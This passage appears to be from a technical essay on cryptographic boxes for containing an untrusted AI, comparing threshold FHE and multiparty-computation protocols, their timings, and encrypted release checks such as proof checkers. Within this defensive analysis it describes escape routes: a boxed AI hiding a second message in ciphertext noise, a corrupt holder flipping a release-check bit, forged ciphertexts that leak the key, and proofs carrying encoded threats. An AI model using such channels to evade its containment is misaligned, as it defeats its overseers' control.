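The mask is needed because the holders can't get the right answer by subtracting their noise shares from their parts after the first step. Here, 500 − 244 and 273 − 17 are both 256, and the total of 512 decrypts to 2, which is wrong. The error arises because the noise shares had wrapped round at 256, which neither holder could see from their own number.

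The masked version can fail in a similar way, but rarely. The mask lies between −128 and 127, so a mask of 125 plus a noise of 5 makes 130, which is out of range, and the message comes out wrong. This happens in 5 of 256 cases in the toy scheme and in about one in a billion with the real parameters. The protocol's statistical security is also about one in a billion, or 30 bits, short of the 40 bits NIST wants.

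A 2025 protocol by Zyskind and colleagues removes this error. The holders also publish the noise plus a mask, but then use MPC to check whether the sum wrapped round and correct it if so. The check compares the published sum with the mask, which must stay secret, and such a comparison usually takes a lot of communication. The holders avoid most of it by preparing single-use, secret-shared lookup tables beforehand. Each table lists the answer for every possible input, shifted by a secret random amount. At decryption, the holders publish only the shifted position and read off their shares of the answer there.

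Lagrange coefficients are not a problem in the protocol by Hu and colleagues. The holders first agree which of them will take part. Each participant then multiplies their share by its coefficient, after which the parts only need to be added.

### What the timings measure

| Protocol | Time per ciphertext on a fast local network | Corruption it withstands |
|---|---|---|
| Dahl and colleagues (2023) | 242–316 ms | Fewer than a third of the holders, malicious |
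| Zyskind and colleagues (2025) | 8.5 ms singly, 0.016 ms in bulk, without preparation | All but one of the holders, malicious |
| Hu and colleagues (2026) | 0.9–4.4 ms in bulk, with preparation | All but one of the holders decrypting, semi-honest |

Zyskind and colleagues report up to 20,000 times the throughput of the 2023 system. This ratio is rough because they had no code for the older system and estimated its throughput from its published running time. Their protocol decrypts 64,319 ciphertexts a second with four holders, a ping time of 1 millisecond and a 1 Gbit connection, but they ran all the holders on one large machine and simulated the network.

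The comparison also leaves out the preparation. By the paper's own figures, each decryption uses up material that takes about 4.5 megabytes of traffic per holder to produce. One page of text therefore needs over 100 gigabytes per holder, or about a quarter of an hour on the same connection. The holders could do this while the AI is still running, so it need not delay a release. The timings also rely on a shortcut that cuts the rounds of messages from nine to five, and the formal proof that it is safe has yet to be written. Without the shortcut, a single decryption might take almost twice as long, which would hardly matter.

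The protocol by Hu and colleagues takes 0.9 milliseconds per ciphertext for a 2-of-3 quorum and 4.4 milliseconds for 11-of-21, averaged over a batch of 20,000. On a slow long-distance network with a 100-millisecond ping time, it takes 5.4 and 42.4 milliseconds. These times include the preparation, so they are more complete than the 2025 figures.

Hu and colleagues assume, however, that corrupt holders are only semi-honest: they follow the protocol but may pool whatever they see. This assumption suits a group of companies that have signed a contract and fear being caught, but it suits a box much less well, since a holder who has taken a bribe to help an AI has no reason to follow the protocol. Hu and colleagues outline an extension to malicious holders but give no timings for it, and they say that comparing their speed with Noah's Ark's is not fair. The 2025 protocol is the better model for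 a box, even though its published speed needs more qualification.

The version that Zyskind and colleagues measured needs every participant, so any one of them can halt it. The same design also works with Shamir shares if most of the holders are honest, and if more than two-thirds are honest, the rest can't stop it. As with any quorum, choosing k and n means trading secrecy against availability.

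### Making the key together

The holders of an FHE key can create it without a dealer, much as the holders in Pedersen's scheme do. Asharov and colleagues noticed that if the holders generate lattice keys using the same random list a, the sum of their public keys is a valid public key for the sum of their secret keys.

The evaluation key is harder to make because it contains an encrypted copy of the secret key, and nobody in a quorum knows the whole secret key to encrypt it. Instead, each holder publishes encrypted information about their own piece, and the group combines it. In the protocol by Hu and colleagues, the part of the evaluation key used for bootstrapping accounts for about 99% of the traffic during key generation.

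Noise builds up here as well. If each holder adds enough noise to protect the key without the others' help, the total variance grows in proportion to the number of holders. Hu and colleagues assume that most holders are honest, so each can add less, as long as the honest holders' combined noise is enough to protect the key. With 21 holders, the variance then doubles instead of growing 21-fold.

Their key generation takes 17.6 seconds for three holders and 91.9 seconds for 21 on the fast network, and up to about 15 minutes on the slow one. It also assumes semi-honest parties. This assumption may be easier to meet during key generation than during decryption, because the holders make the key only once, before the box contains anything worth stealing, and could do it in one room with observers present. But a holder who learned the key during generation could use it for as long as the ciphertexts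 exist.

### When the encrypted program is hostile

People usually propose threshold FHE for cases such as several hospitals pooling their records, where everyone knows the program and nobody expects it to attack them. A boxed AI might attack them. It can't see the key or the noise, but it chooses the values it computes with, and in some schemes those values affect the noise.

Passelègue and Stehlé show how this happens in two common families of FHE, B/FV and CKKS. When a machine multiplies encryptions of m₁ and m₂ whose noises are e₁ and e₂, the noise in the result is roughly m₁e₂ + m₂e₁. A program that computes 0 × 0 + 0 × 0 and one that computes 1,000 × 1,000 − 1,000 × 1,000 both get 0, but the second leaves far more noise. Anyone who can see the noise, even with a little flooding noise added, learns something about how the program reached its answer.

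A boxed AI could use this as a second way of communicating. It might write an innocent answer that passes the release check, while arranging its calculations so that some ciphertexts carry a lot of noise and others very little. The pattern of noise would encode another message, which no check had examined. Nobody has demonstrated this, and an AI would have to know a good deal about the encryption to do it. The possibility is still a reason to insist on either full noise flooding or complete removal of the noise.

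Several groups have tried to use a small flood. In 2023 Boudgoust and Scholl proposed a general method whose flood grows only with the number of decryptions. Passelègue and Stehlé answered with a counterexample, an FHE scheme that meets the method's requirements but becomes insecure when used with it. In their scheme the noise depends on the message multiplied by the key, so whoever chooses the message can choose which facts about the key appear in the noise. Although the scheme is contrived, it refutes the proof, because the method was meant to work for every scheme of its type. Boudgoust and Scholl have since limited their claim to attackers who fix all their requests in advance.

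Passelègue and Stehlé's solution moves the flooding to a server, which adds a huge amount of noise to the finished ciphertext and then shrinks the ciphertext before passing it on, so the holders need to add very little noise themselves. This works only if the server is honest and keeps its random numbers secret from the holders. That may be acceptable to a company running a cloud service, but for a boxed AI it brings back a single party whom everyone has to trust.

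The stronger security definitions cover a hostile program. They involve an imaginary simulator that receives the corrupt holders' shares and the decrypted message, and must invent the honest holders' parts of the decryption. If nobody can tell the invented parts from real ones, the real parts reveal nothing beyond the message. The attacker in the definition chooses the programs and their inputs, and can choose new ones after seeing earlier decryptions. This covers an AI that has planned its calculations with a corrupt holder in mind. Whatever the AI computes, k−1 corrupt holders learn the released message and nothing more about the key or the box.

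The definition doesn't cover what the message does to its readers or which ciphertexts are safe to decrypt, and decrypting the wrong ones can reveal the key. Suppose someone gives the toy quorum the ciphertext a = (768, 0), b = 0. Nobody made it by encrypting anything, but the holders can decrypt it like any other. They compute −768 × 3, which is 768 modulo 1024 and rounds to 3. If they are then given a = (0, 768), b = 0, it decrypts to 2, and the two results together are the key, (3, 2).

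No treatment of the noise can prevent this, because the leak is in the correctly decrypted message. Zyskind and colleagues stress that their protocol is only one component of a secure system and that honest holders must refuse any ciphertext not known to be well formed. The holders can't check this by inspecting the ciphertext, because an attacker can make a fake look random by adding a fresh encryption of zero.

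Whoever controls the machines that supply ciphertexts to the quorum may be able to steal the key without corrupting any holder. The holders therefore need evidence that a ciphertext came from running the agreed program on the agreed input. Running a program under FHE usually involves no randomness, so a second set of machines could repeat the run and compare the results, doubling the computation.

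### Whether the quorum is the bottleneck

None of these protocols is a finished product. Hu and colleagues warn that their code is not hardened against side channels and should not be used as it is. The best prospect of something sturdier is NIST's call for threshold schemes, issued in final form on January 20, 2026. Teams submitted 60 preview write-ups in three rounds, and the last round of talks ended on October 13. Five are in the category for fully homomorphic encryption, from the encryption company Zama and teams called PANTHERIA, Kryptallage, MOZI and Tulva.

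The teams will next submit full packages, each with a specification, open-source code and test results, but NIST has yet to confirm the deadlines. After a period of public analysis, NIST intends to write a report that may recommend further steps but will not set a standard. Anyone building a box in the next year or two would therefore be working with research code.

Threshold decryption is fast enough, however. At one bit per ciphertext, the 2-of-3 quorum in *Ajax* decrypts a page of text in about 22 seconds, and the 11-of-21 quorum takes less than two minutes. Zyskind and colleagues' protocol needs under half a second for four holders on a fast network. With 16 holders on a slow connection, it needs about 47 seconds once the tables are ready. The AI's own computation, running thousands of times slower than normal, would take far longer than decryption, and so would the holders' discussion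 of whether to release the page.

Fast decryption removes a limit that the older system imposed by accident. At three bits a second, a quorum tricked into releasing a gigabyte of data would have needed about 80 years on one machine, so someone would probably have noticed before it finished. At 64,000 bits a second, the release takes a day and a half. The holders can restore the limit by rationing their lookup tables, since each table works only once. If they prepare enough for 24,000 ciphertexts, they can decrypt one page, and must then agree to prepare more before anyone can read another. This limits how much a deceived quorum can release, but it doesn't restrain k holders who collude.

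## Running the AI on shares, with no key at all

Threshold decryption still leaves a complete encrypted AI in one place, and a key that k holders can use to decrypt it. The holders could instead split the AI itself. Each holder's machine would get one share of every number in the program and its data, and the machines would run the program together by multiparty computation (MPC). The newest decryption protocols already use MPC for their last few steps. Here the whole program would run under MPC, so nobody would create a decryption key.

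Lysandre Terrisse proposed this as a box for dangerous AI in July 2026, using methods that date from 1988. Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Avi Wigderson discovered one version, and David Chaum, Claude Crépeau and Ivan Damgård independently discovered another. Terrisse wanted a box that would hold against someone with unlimited computing power, which practical FHE schemes cannot guarantee. He had earlier suggested a quantum protocol for this, but then found that it leaked the code it was meant to hide.

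In Terrisse's design, one person splits the dangerous program into shares and sends them to Alice, Bob and Charlie. The three run a publicly known interpreter on the program, which none of them can see, and send back shares of the result. His example of an interpreter is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules and can carry out any computation. Alice, Bob and Charlie learn only the size of the grid and the number of steps. The sender can disguise even these by padding the grid and having the machines run longer than necessary, with the answer stored where the extra steps won't erase it.

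An AI built as a neural network doesn't need an interpreter. Its architecture fixes which numbers to add and multiply, and its weights hold what it has learned. The machines can all know the architecture while the weights stay split among them.

### Adding and multiplying shares

In the earlier example of Shamir's method, the line 7 + 3x modulo 17 hides the number 7, and the three holders have the shares 10, 13 and 16. Suppose a second line, 2 + 5x modulo 17, hides the number 2, and the same holders have its shares 7, 12 and 0.

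To add the two numbers, each machine adds its own two shares, which gives 0, 8 and 16. These are points on the line 9 + 8x, so they are shares of 9. The machines don't have to exchange any messages.

Multiplication starts in the same way. Each machine multiplies its two shares, which gives 2, 3 and 0. These points lie on the product of the two lines:

(7 + 3x)(2 + 5x) = 14 + 7x + 15x² (modulo 17)

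The height at x = 0 is 14, which is correct. But multiplying two lines gives a parabola, and recovering a parabola takes three points instead of two. If the first and third holders treated their results as points on a line, they would get 10 × 2 + 8 × 0, which is 3 modulo 17, not 14. Multiplying by another shared number would produce a curve that takes four points to recover, and there are only three machines.

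So after each multiplication, the machines have to turn the parabola back into a line without revealing the 14. Terrisse's version does this with a random number that is hidden from all of them, 6 in this example.

1. **Preparation.** The machines share the 6 twice, once on the parabola 6 + x + 3x² and once on the line 6 + 5x. The parabola gives them the shares 10, 3 and 2, and the line gives them 11, 16 and 4. Each machine contributes a random part to both curves, so none of them knows the total.
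2. **Masking.** Each machine adds its parabola share to its product, which gives 12, 6 and 2.
3. **Opening.** They publish these three numbers and work out the height at x = 0. It is 3 × 12 − 3 × 6 + 2 = 20, or 3 modulo 17. This is 14 + 6, and it reveals nothing about the 14 because the 6 is random.
4. **Unmasking.** Each machine subtracts its line share from 3, which gives 9, 4 and 16. These are points on the line 14 − 5x, so any two machines could now recover the product.

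The mask in step 2 has to be a parabola because a line would leave the 15 in front of x² unchanged in the published curve. That 15 is the product of the two original slopes, and a machine holding one point on each original line could use it to narrow down the two secrets.

To run ordinary programs, the machines need addition to act as XOR. Terrisse uses a number system with four elements, in which 1 + 1 = 0. Adding bits is then XOR and multiplying them is AND, and those two operations are enough to build any program. A system of only 0 and 1 would be too small, because three machines need three different positions on the line besides x = 0, where the secret is.

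### Why five machines cannot all be necessary

A k-of-n quorum uses polynomials of degree k−1. The product of two of them has degree 2k−2, and recovering it takes 2k−1 points, so n must be at least 2k−1. Five machines can form a 3-of-5 quorum but not a 4-of-5 or 5-of-5 one.

No protocol can avoid this limit without a computational assumption. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a secret bit and want to learn the AND of the two bits and nothing else. When Alice's bit is 0, the answer is 0 whatever Bob's bit is, so their conversation must look the same to her whether his bit is 0 or 1. The same applies to Bob when his bit is 0. The three cases in which at least one bit is 0 must therefore produce the same conversations with the same probabilities.

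Alice and Bob each reply based on their own bit and the messages so far. The probability of any particular conversation is therefore the product of two factors, one that depends on Alice's bit and one that depends on Bob's. If changing either bit from 0 to 1 on its own doesn't affect this probability, changing both doesn't either. The conversation when both bits are 1 would then look like all the others, and Alice and Bob would get the wrong answer.

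The argument extends to larger groups. If four machines could compute an AND while every pair learned nothing, Alice could run two and Bob the other two, and they would have the impossible protocol. So the k−1 machines that learn nothing must always be fewer than half.

Terrisse's version also assumes that the machines are semi-honest. Suppose the third machine breaks the rules in step 3 by publishing 3 instead of 2. The height comes out as 4, and the machines carry on with a product of 15 instead of 14. The other machines don't detect the error, because any three points fit some parabola. The dishonest machine hasn't learned the product, but it has added 1 to it. If the product were a bit giving the result of a release check, adding 1 would flip it, so one corrupt holder could turn a fail into a pass.

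The 1988 papers include extra steps that defeat this kind of cheating if fewer than a third of the machines are corrupt. This means n must be at least 3k−2.

| Machines (n) | Largest k, semi-honest | Largest k, malicious | Largest k with threshold FHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 10 |

If k is 1, any machine could read the AI by itself, so three machines give no protection in the malicious case. The limits on k are a drawback for a box because they rule out values well above half of n, which its operators would probably want.

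Protocols that accept some computational assumption can go further. *FuseFSS* (2026) describes a system that runs language models on two servers, neither of which can read anything alone. The system assumes semi-honest servers, and each run uses up a fresh set of keys that someone must generate beforehand. If a single dealer generates them, the dealer and either server could together read the AI.

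### Who can read the AI

At the end of Terrisse's protocol, Alice, Bob and Charlie send their output shares to the person who gave them the program. That person combines the shares and reads the result, and also had the whole program in readable form at the start. This suits Terrisse's purpose, which is to let someone run a dangerous program safely. But it gives one person the same power as a single key holder, with the same exposure to persuasion, threats and bribes.

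The holders would divide that power by keeping their output shares and each deciding whether to hand one over. Any k of them could then release an answer. This is simpler than threshold decryption because the shares contain no noise that has to stay secret. It is also safer in one respect, since shares of one answer reveal only that answer, whereas a threshold FHE quorum that decrypts a forged ciphertext can reveal the key to everything in the box.

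Dividing control over the AI's creation is harder, because a company that trains the AI in the ordinary way and then splits it can keep a copy. *FHE Can't Save Us* sketches an arrangement where representatives of different countries or institutions split the code and data for training, alignment and evaluation. They would run everything by MPC, and a quorum would decrypt the result only if it passed a safety test. The AI would also run under FHE, so the key holders and the machine operators could be different people. According to the post, two separate groups would probably be harder to coordinate but also harder for any one party to control.

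A box that runs on shares alone can't have this separation, because the people who run the machines hold everything they need to read the AI. Any k of them can copy their machines' memory and combine the copies on a private computer. The other holders wouldn't notice, because the run continues normally and they still receive all the right messages. In a threshold FHE box, k corrupt key holders would also need the ciphertexts, and the people guarding those might refuse to hand them over or raise the alarm.

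Thieves who break into k machines get the same access. The holders can make this harder by regularly refreshing their shares of the weights, as they would with shares of a key.

### What the computation costs

Terrisse wrote his protocol in Python and tested it on cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that change by fixed rules. One step of the Game of Life on a large pattern took about a second, three times as long as without the protocol. Rule 110, a one-dimensional automaton that can also carry out any computation, ran at about 4,000 steps a second on 256 cells. Rule 60 ran at about 133,000, because it uses only XOR and needs no multiplication of shares. The three "machines" were separate lists in one computer's memory, so the timings include the extra arithmetic but no waiting for messages.

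He claims more generally that, for a fixed number of machines, each operation becomes a fixed number of operations, so a long program slows down by the same factor as a short one. *FHE Can't Save Us* sounds much more pessimistic. It puts the slowdown from FHE at a thousandfold to a millionfold, and predicts that MPC would add a further factor of about a hundred or more.

These two figures for MPC measure different things. Terrisse counts the arithmetic when MPC replaces FHE. The hundredfold estimate also depends on the network, and it applies when machines jointly carry out a computation already under FHE. A box hardly needs both for the whole run, because an AI that runs on shares doesn't need FHE, and if it runs under FHE instead, the holders need MPC only to create the key and decrypt the output, which takes seconds or minutes.

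The post also gives a formula in which the computation required for FHE doubles with each additional sequential step. With bootstrapping, it should instead grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps, and recent work on language models supports this. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) presents Themis, which runs a model with eight billion weights on one GPU. Themis takes about six minutes to put an input of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) through all 32 layers. An earlier system, THOR, takes about 28 minutes on the same hardware. Judging by the GPU's memory and arithmetic speeds, the unencrypted model would take roughly ten milliseconds, which makes Themis tens of thousands of times slower.

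That is well within the range in *FHE Can't Save Us*, but the post's figure of about nine seconds to multiply two encrypted 32-bit numbers is misleading here. At that rate, the trillion or so multiplications in this example would take nearly 300,000 years, but Themis uses CKKS, a scheme that packs thousands of approximate numbers into one ciphertext and works on all of them at once. *Cachemir* (2026), which also runs models of this size, packs 32,768 into each ciphertext.

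Themis is designed to hide a user's prompt from the company that runs the model and can already see the weights. A box would have to encrypt the weights too. With *Cachemir*'s settings, a full-sized ciphertext takes about 29 megabytes, or nearly 900 bytes for each number instead of the usual two. The weights would grow from 16 gigabytes to as much as seven terabytes. Multiplying two encrypted numbers also takes more work than multiplying an encrypted number by a known one. *TurboFHE* (2026) spreads encrypted inference over several GPUs, but still describes it as demanding in computation and memory.

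*Meeting in the Middle* (Magri, Marsh and Gebheim, 2026) argues that researchers should design the model and the encryption together. A neural network performs the same sequence of operations on every input, so programmers can work out in advance when to bootstrap. They could also train models that use simple polynomials in place of functions that take a lot of computation under encryption. This might suit people who train an AI specifically for a box, but it would help less for people boxing an existing model.

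Shares take up far less room, since each machine stores one number for each weight. Neural networks also suit the 1988 protocols, because most of their work is adding up long rows of products. The machines can add the products while they are still points on parabolas and then turn only the total back into a line. A row of 4,096 products needs one round of masking and opening instead of 4,096.

The other parts of a network are harder. Choosing the larger of two numbers, for example, isn't a simple sum or product, so the machines need several rounds of messages to do it. Using fewer rounds can be risky. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026), which tests networks shared among 11 to 63 parties, builds on an earlier system that multiplied a series of numbers in a single round. That step turned out to leak private data, so the researchers used a slower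 one when they reran the earlier system.

Terrisse's constant factor also holds only for a fixed number of machines. In tests of small neural networks, *Federated Inference* (2026) found that going from two parties to five raised the running time from under a second to several seconds, even with no network between them.

For a language model, the closest counterpart to Themis is PUMA, one of the earlier systems cited by *FESC* (2026). The "five minutes" in the PUMA paper's title is the time that secure inference of LLaMA-7B, a model of about the same size, took to produce a single token on ordinary processors in 2023. Later systems use GPUs, and *FuseFSS* reduces each of the four overheads it measures by between 16% and 26% compared with Sigma, the previous best system of its type, on a smaller model called BERT-large. These systems and Themis differ too much in hardware and security assumptions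 for an exact comparison. MPC is probably faster than FHE when the machines are close together, but the threefold slowdown in Terrisse's test is a poor guide to the overhead for a language model.

### Putting the machines far apart

The machines in a share-based box shouldn't be too close together. The secrecy guarantee covers any k−1 machines, but k of them together contain the AI. If two machines in a 2-of-3 scheme are in the same room, a receiver that picks up radio emissions from both might reconstruct what the AI is computing. An FHE box doesn't have this problem, because everything on the computing machines is ciphertext.

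Researchers have confirmed hidden channels between computers up to 87.5 metres apart and suspect that some reach hundreds of metres. Terrisse therefore recommends at least a kilometre between machines, and says that even this may not be enough. He would also put each machine in a secure facility, perhaps underground, with radio shielding and only one guarded wire to each of the others. Separate sites also make it harder for one burglar or one court to obtain k shares.

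Distance slows the computation, however, because every round of multiplication has to wait for messages. A message between opposite sides of the Earth would realistically take about 0.1 seconds. Terrisse estimates about 0.05 seconds, but that is for light travelling straight through the planet, while a cable has to go round it and light travels about a third more slowly in glass.

The machines can avoid some of the waiting by preparing the random numbers in advance, which leaves only the opening in step 3 to do during the run, and by doing all independent multiplications in the same round. With more machines, they can also postpone turning the curve back into a line. A 2-of-5 group needs to do so only after every second layer of multiplications, because multiplying two parabolas gives a curve of degree four, which five machines can still recover. But this uses the extra machines for speed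 instead of secrecy. Any two of the five could still read the AI, and there would be ten possible pairs instead of three.

The remaining delay depends on how many rounds the model needs. Suppose each of the 32 layers in a model like Llama 3 8B took 100 rounds. One token would then take 3,200 rounds. With machines on opposite sides of the world, those rounds would take over five minutes even if the arithmetic were instantaneous, and a page of about 750 tokens would take almost three days. With sites 200 kilometres apart, the waiting would be about 40 minutes a page.

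Published tests cover shorter distances than an international group of holders would probably want. *FuseFSS* projects its speed for delays of up to 4 milliseconds. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* simulates a round trip of 40 milliseconds, enough for sites up to about 4,000 kilometres apart. Under threshold FHE, the key holders can live on different continents without slowing the AI, because they exchange messages only when they create the key and when they decrypt.

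### What AI has found out about lattices

FHE's advantages depend on certain lattice problems staying hard, and in 2026 AI models began to find new attacks on lattice cryptography. The most relevant, which Anthropic published on November 30, is a quantum algorithm for some structured versions of Learning With Errors. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows far more slowly than exponential time as the problem gets larger.

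The new attack doesn't help at the sizes people use today. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes as a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, found that it needs far more computing power than the best known attacks against ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's lattice-based standards. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of these standards, according to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*.

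The attack is more worrying for FHE than for these standards. A structured lattice consists of repeating blocks, and the attack weakens the extra protection that comes from making the blocks larger. ML-KEM keeps its blocks at size 256 and gains security by using more of them. FHE schemes use much larger blocks, of size 65,536 in *Cachemir*. Their size may add less quantum security than cryptographers had thought, though an attack that is hopeless at 256 doesn't become practical just because the blocks are larger. FHE also needs a much larger modulus relative to its noise, which makes the lattice problem easier. The panel's estimates are for the NIST standards and can't simply be applied to FHE.

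There are precedents for FHE being threatened first. An efficient quantum attack breaks Gentry's original 2009 system in its standard structured form (cr.yp.to blog, 2026). In 2024 a researcher announced a quantum algorithm that would have broken lattice-based FHE but only come closer to breaking NIST's schemes. Reviewers soon found a fatal error in it (Schneier, 2024, *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*).

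IT-Administrator also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that run in slightly less than exponential time on ordinary computers. They build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. A box's builders have at least as much reason to follow this work, since the attacks don't require a quantum computer.

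The July attack on the signature scheme HAWK has less bearing on FHE. HAWK relied on it being hard to recognise when two lattices are the same lattice in disguise, which is a different problem from Learning With Errors. According to *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, the attack doesn't even carry over to Falcon, a related signature scheme.

None of these results breaks FHE as people use it today, but avoiding structured lattices altogether makes FHE much less efficient. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers*, Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks the findings affect the efficient FHE schemes, including CKKS. An older scheme, GSW, can avoid the problem by using unstructured lattices, but it is very inefficient. Themis and *Cachemir* both use CKKS, so a builder who wanted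 to avoid structured lattices could not count on Themis's six minutes.

Running the AI on shares avoids lattices altogether, but only if the links between the machines are secret too, as Terrisse's protocol assumes. If the holders protect the links with ordinary encryption, an eavesdropper can record the traffic and read the shares in it once someone breaks the encryption. This is already a risk, because the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 are in cryptography that protects internet traffic now. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027. ML-KEM would protect the links better, but it would make the box depend on a structured lattice again.

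The holders could avoid any such assumption with one-time pads. Before sending a message, a machine would add to it a string of random digits of the same length, and the receiving machine would subtract that string. No amount of computing power can break this encryption if the machines use each string only once. Couriers would have to deliver the strings on disks beforehand, and the AI could run only until the strings were used up.

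## Checking an output before anyone can read it

Whether a boxed AI runs on ciphertexts or on shares, the machines can test its answer before anyone reads it. The test, or release check, is an ordinary program V that takes an answer y and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The operators write V in the open before the AI runs. The machines then run V on the encrypted answer the same way they ran the AI and get V(y), a single encrypted bit.

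### Two ways to use the result

In Christiano's scheme, the key holders decrypt V(y) first and decrypt the answer y only if V(y) is 1. Alternatively, the machines can multiply each bit of y by V(y) while everything is still encrypted, and the holders decrypt only the product. If y is 1011, they see 1011 if it passes and 0000 if it fails. The machines should also put V(y) in front, which gives 11011 or 00000, so that nobody mistakes an accepted answer of all zeros for a rejection.

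If the output fails the check, holders using either method learn only that the AI gave no acceptable answer. If it passes, holders who decrypted the bit first know that an approved answer exists before they have read any of it, so they can take a week to decide who should read it, or whether anyone should. Holders who decrypt the product have to commit to revealing any approved answer before they know whether there is one.

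On the other hand, decrypting the bit first means keeping the encrypted answer y until the holders have seen the result, so curious holders could still decrypt a rejected answer. If the holders decrypt the product instead, the operators can delete the original y as soon as the multiplication is done, before anyone knows whether it passed. In a box that runs on shares, a rejected answer can't be recovered once n−k+1 holders have erased their shares of it. Neither method stops k holders from skipping the check and decrypting y directly. Preventing that takes other mechanisms.

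The zeros can also leak the rejected answer. In B/FV and CKKS, the noise left by a multiplication depends on the numbers multiplied. When V(y) is 0, the noise in each product is roughly the rejected bit times the noise in V(y), so a rejected 1 leaves more noise than a rejected 0. Anyone who could see the noise might work out the answer from it, even though the holders would decrypt only zeros. This is another reason for a quorum to drown the noise thoroughly or remove it.

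### A proof checker in the box

Suppose the operators want to know whether a mathematical conjecture is true.

1. People write the conjecture in a formal language such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof.
2. The machines run the encrypted AI for a fixed time, and it writes a proof into a space of fixed size.
3. The machines run a proof checker on that space, still under encryption. V(y) is 1 if every step follows from the accepted axioms and the conclusion is the stated conjecture.
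4. The operators delete the AI and its proof, and the holders decrypt V(y) alone. They learn either "proved" or "not proved".

Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010) points out that a valid proof might also contain an encoded threat that tricks its readers into giving the AI more influence. A proof checker tests only the logic and ignores whatever else the text might convey, so there is a reason to delete even a good proof, though doing so may seem wasteful.

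One reader objected that Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes a secure checker impossible, because any system that can handle arithmetic can't decide some statements. Others replied that this confuses finding proofs with checking them. A checker only has to decide whether each line of a proof follows from earlier ones, not whether a statement is provable, and it rejects a proof that has a gap.

Christiano's example in 2010 was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI model Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that volunteers certified it within a day. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, one independent checker accepted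 the proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three. An answer can therefore be far too long for people to read and still be checked exactly.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* notes that Lean confirms that an argument establishes the claim at the top of the file but doesn't check whether that claim is the famous problem. A statement of the problem was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it, and the volunteers used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it. A box would need the same precautions, so its operators should write the statement themselves, and V should reject any proof that adds its own assumptions.

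Lean is also a general-purpose programming language, and *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warns that malicious code in a Lean file can spoil the verification or destroy other files. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the volunteers avoided this by checking an inert export of the proof. A boxed AI should also submit such an export, so that the checker never runs the AI's code.

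The checker could still have bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* says Lean has had some. But people have written checkers in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. A box could run several checkers and multiply their results, so that an answer passes only if all of them accept it.

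Readers of *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* debated how much using multiple checkers would help. One argued that if each of two checkers has a 50% chance of containing a hole the AI can exploit, and the holes are unrelated, the AI has only a 25% chance of fooling both. Another asked how anyone could know that the holes were unrelated. The doubt is reasonable, since checkers are often built on the same ideas even when they share no code, and a badly stated theorem would get past all of them.

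### What the check would demand

*FHE Can't Save Us* estimates that fully homomorphic encryption makes computation a thousand to a million times slower. At that rate, the three-minute check of the Riemann proof would take between two days and six years, and the 28-minute check would take between three weeks and half a century.

Even this may be optimistic, because a proof checker constantly reads from memory. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* compares programs that check the whole of Mathlib, and those that succeed use between 2.5 and 13.4 gigabytes. Encryption hides which part of the memory the checker is reading, so the simplest method is to go through all of it at every lookup. One of Christiano's readers calculated that a program with 500 megabytes of memory would run at least 500 million times slower for this reason alone. Christiano agreed that such a program would be very slow,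 but expected languages like Lisp, which suit parallel computation, to do much better.

The AI could also do some of the work by submitting, along with its proof, a log of every memory access the checker will make. The machines would sort the log by memory location and confirm that each lookup returns whatever the checker last stored there. They would no longer need to search the whole memory for each lookup, and a false log would make the answer fail the check.

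Storage is less of an obstacle. Mathlib's export takes 5.9 gigabytes, and a proof of that size would fill about 190 terabytes once encrypted, which a large data centre could easily hold. This assumes one bit per ciphertext, 1,024 numbers in the key and four bytes for each number.

Nobody has published a Lean check under FHE. In the nearest experiment, *microLean and macroLean*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an existing Lean checker inside a zero-knowledge proof system, which lets someone who has a proof convince others that it is valid without showing it to them. They found the approach viable but limited by present tools. As with a check under FHE, the result is the single word "proved", but the person running the checker can see the proof, which makes the computation much easier.

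The operators also have to set the limits in advance, because a program under encryption can't stop early or run longer than planned. When the proof checker lean4lean checked the Riemann proof, five of the 175,187 files hit its limit on computation steps. They passed once somebody raised the limit. In a box, those five files would have made a correct proof fail, and the operators couldn't have told why. A box with room for a million lines would also have cut the proof off long before the end.

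A shorter proof would be easier to check under encryption. Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to reduce the proof to 76,000 lines, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. If checking time falls in proportion to length, the encrypted check would take between 15 minutes and ten days.

### How much gets out

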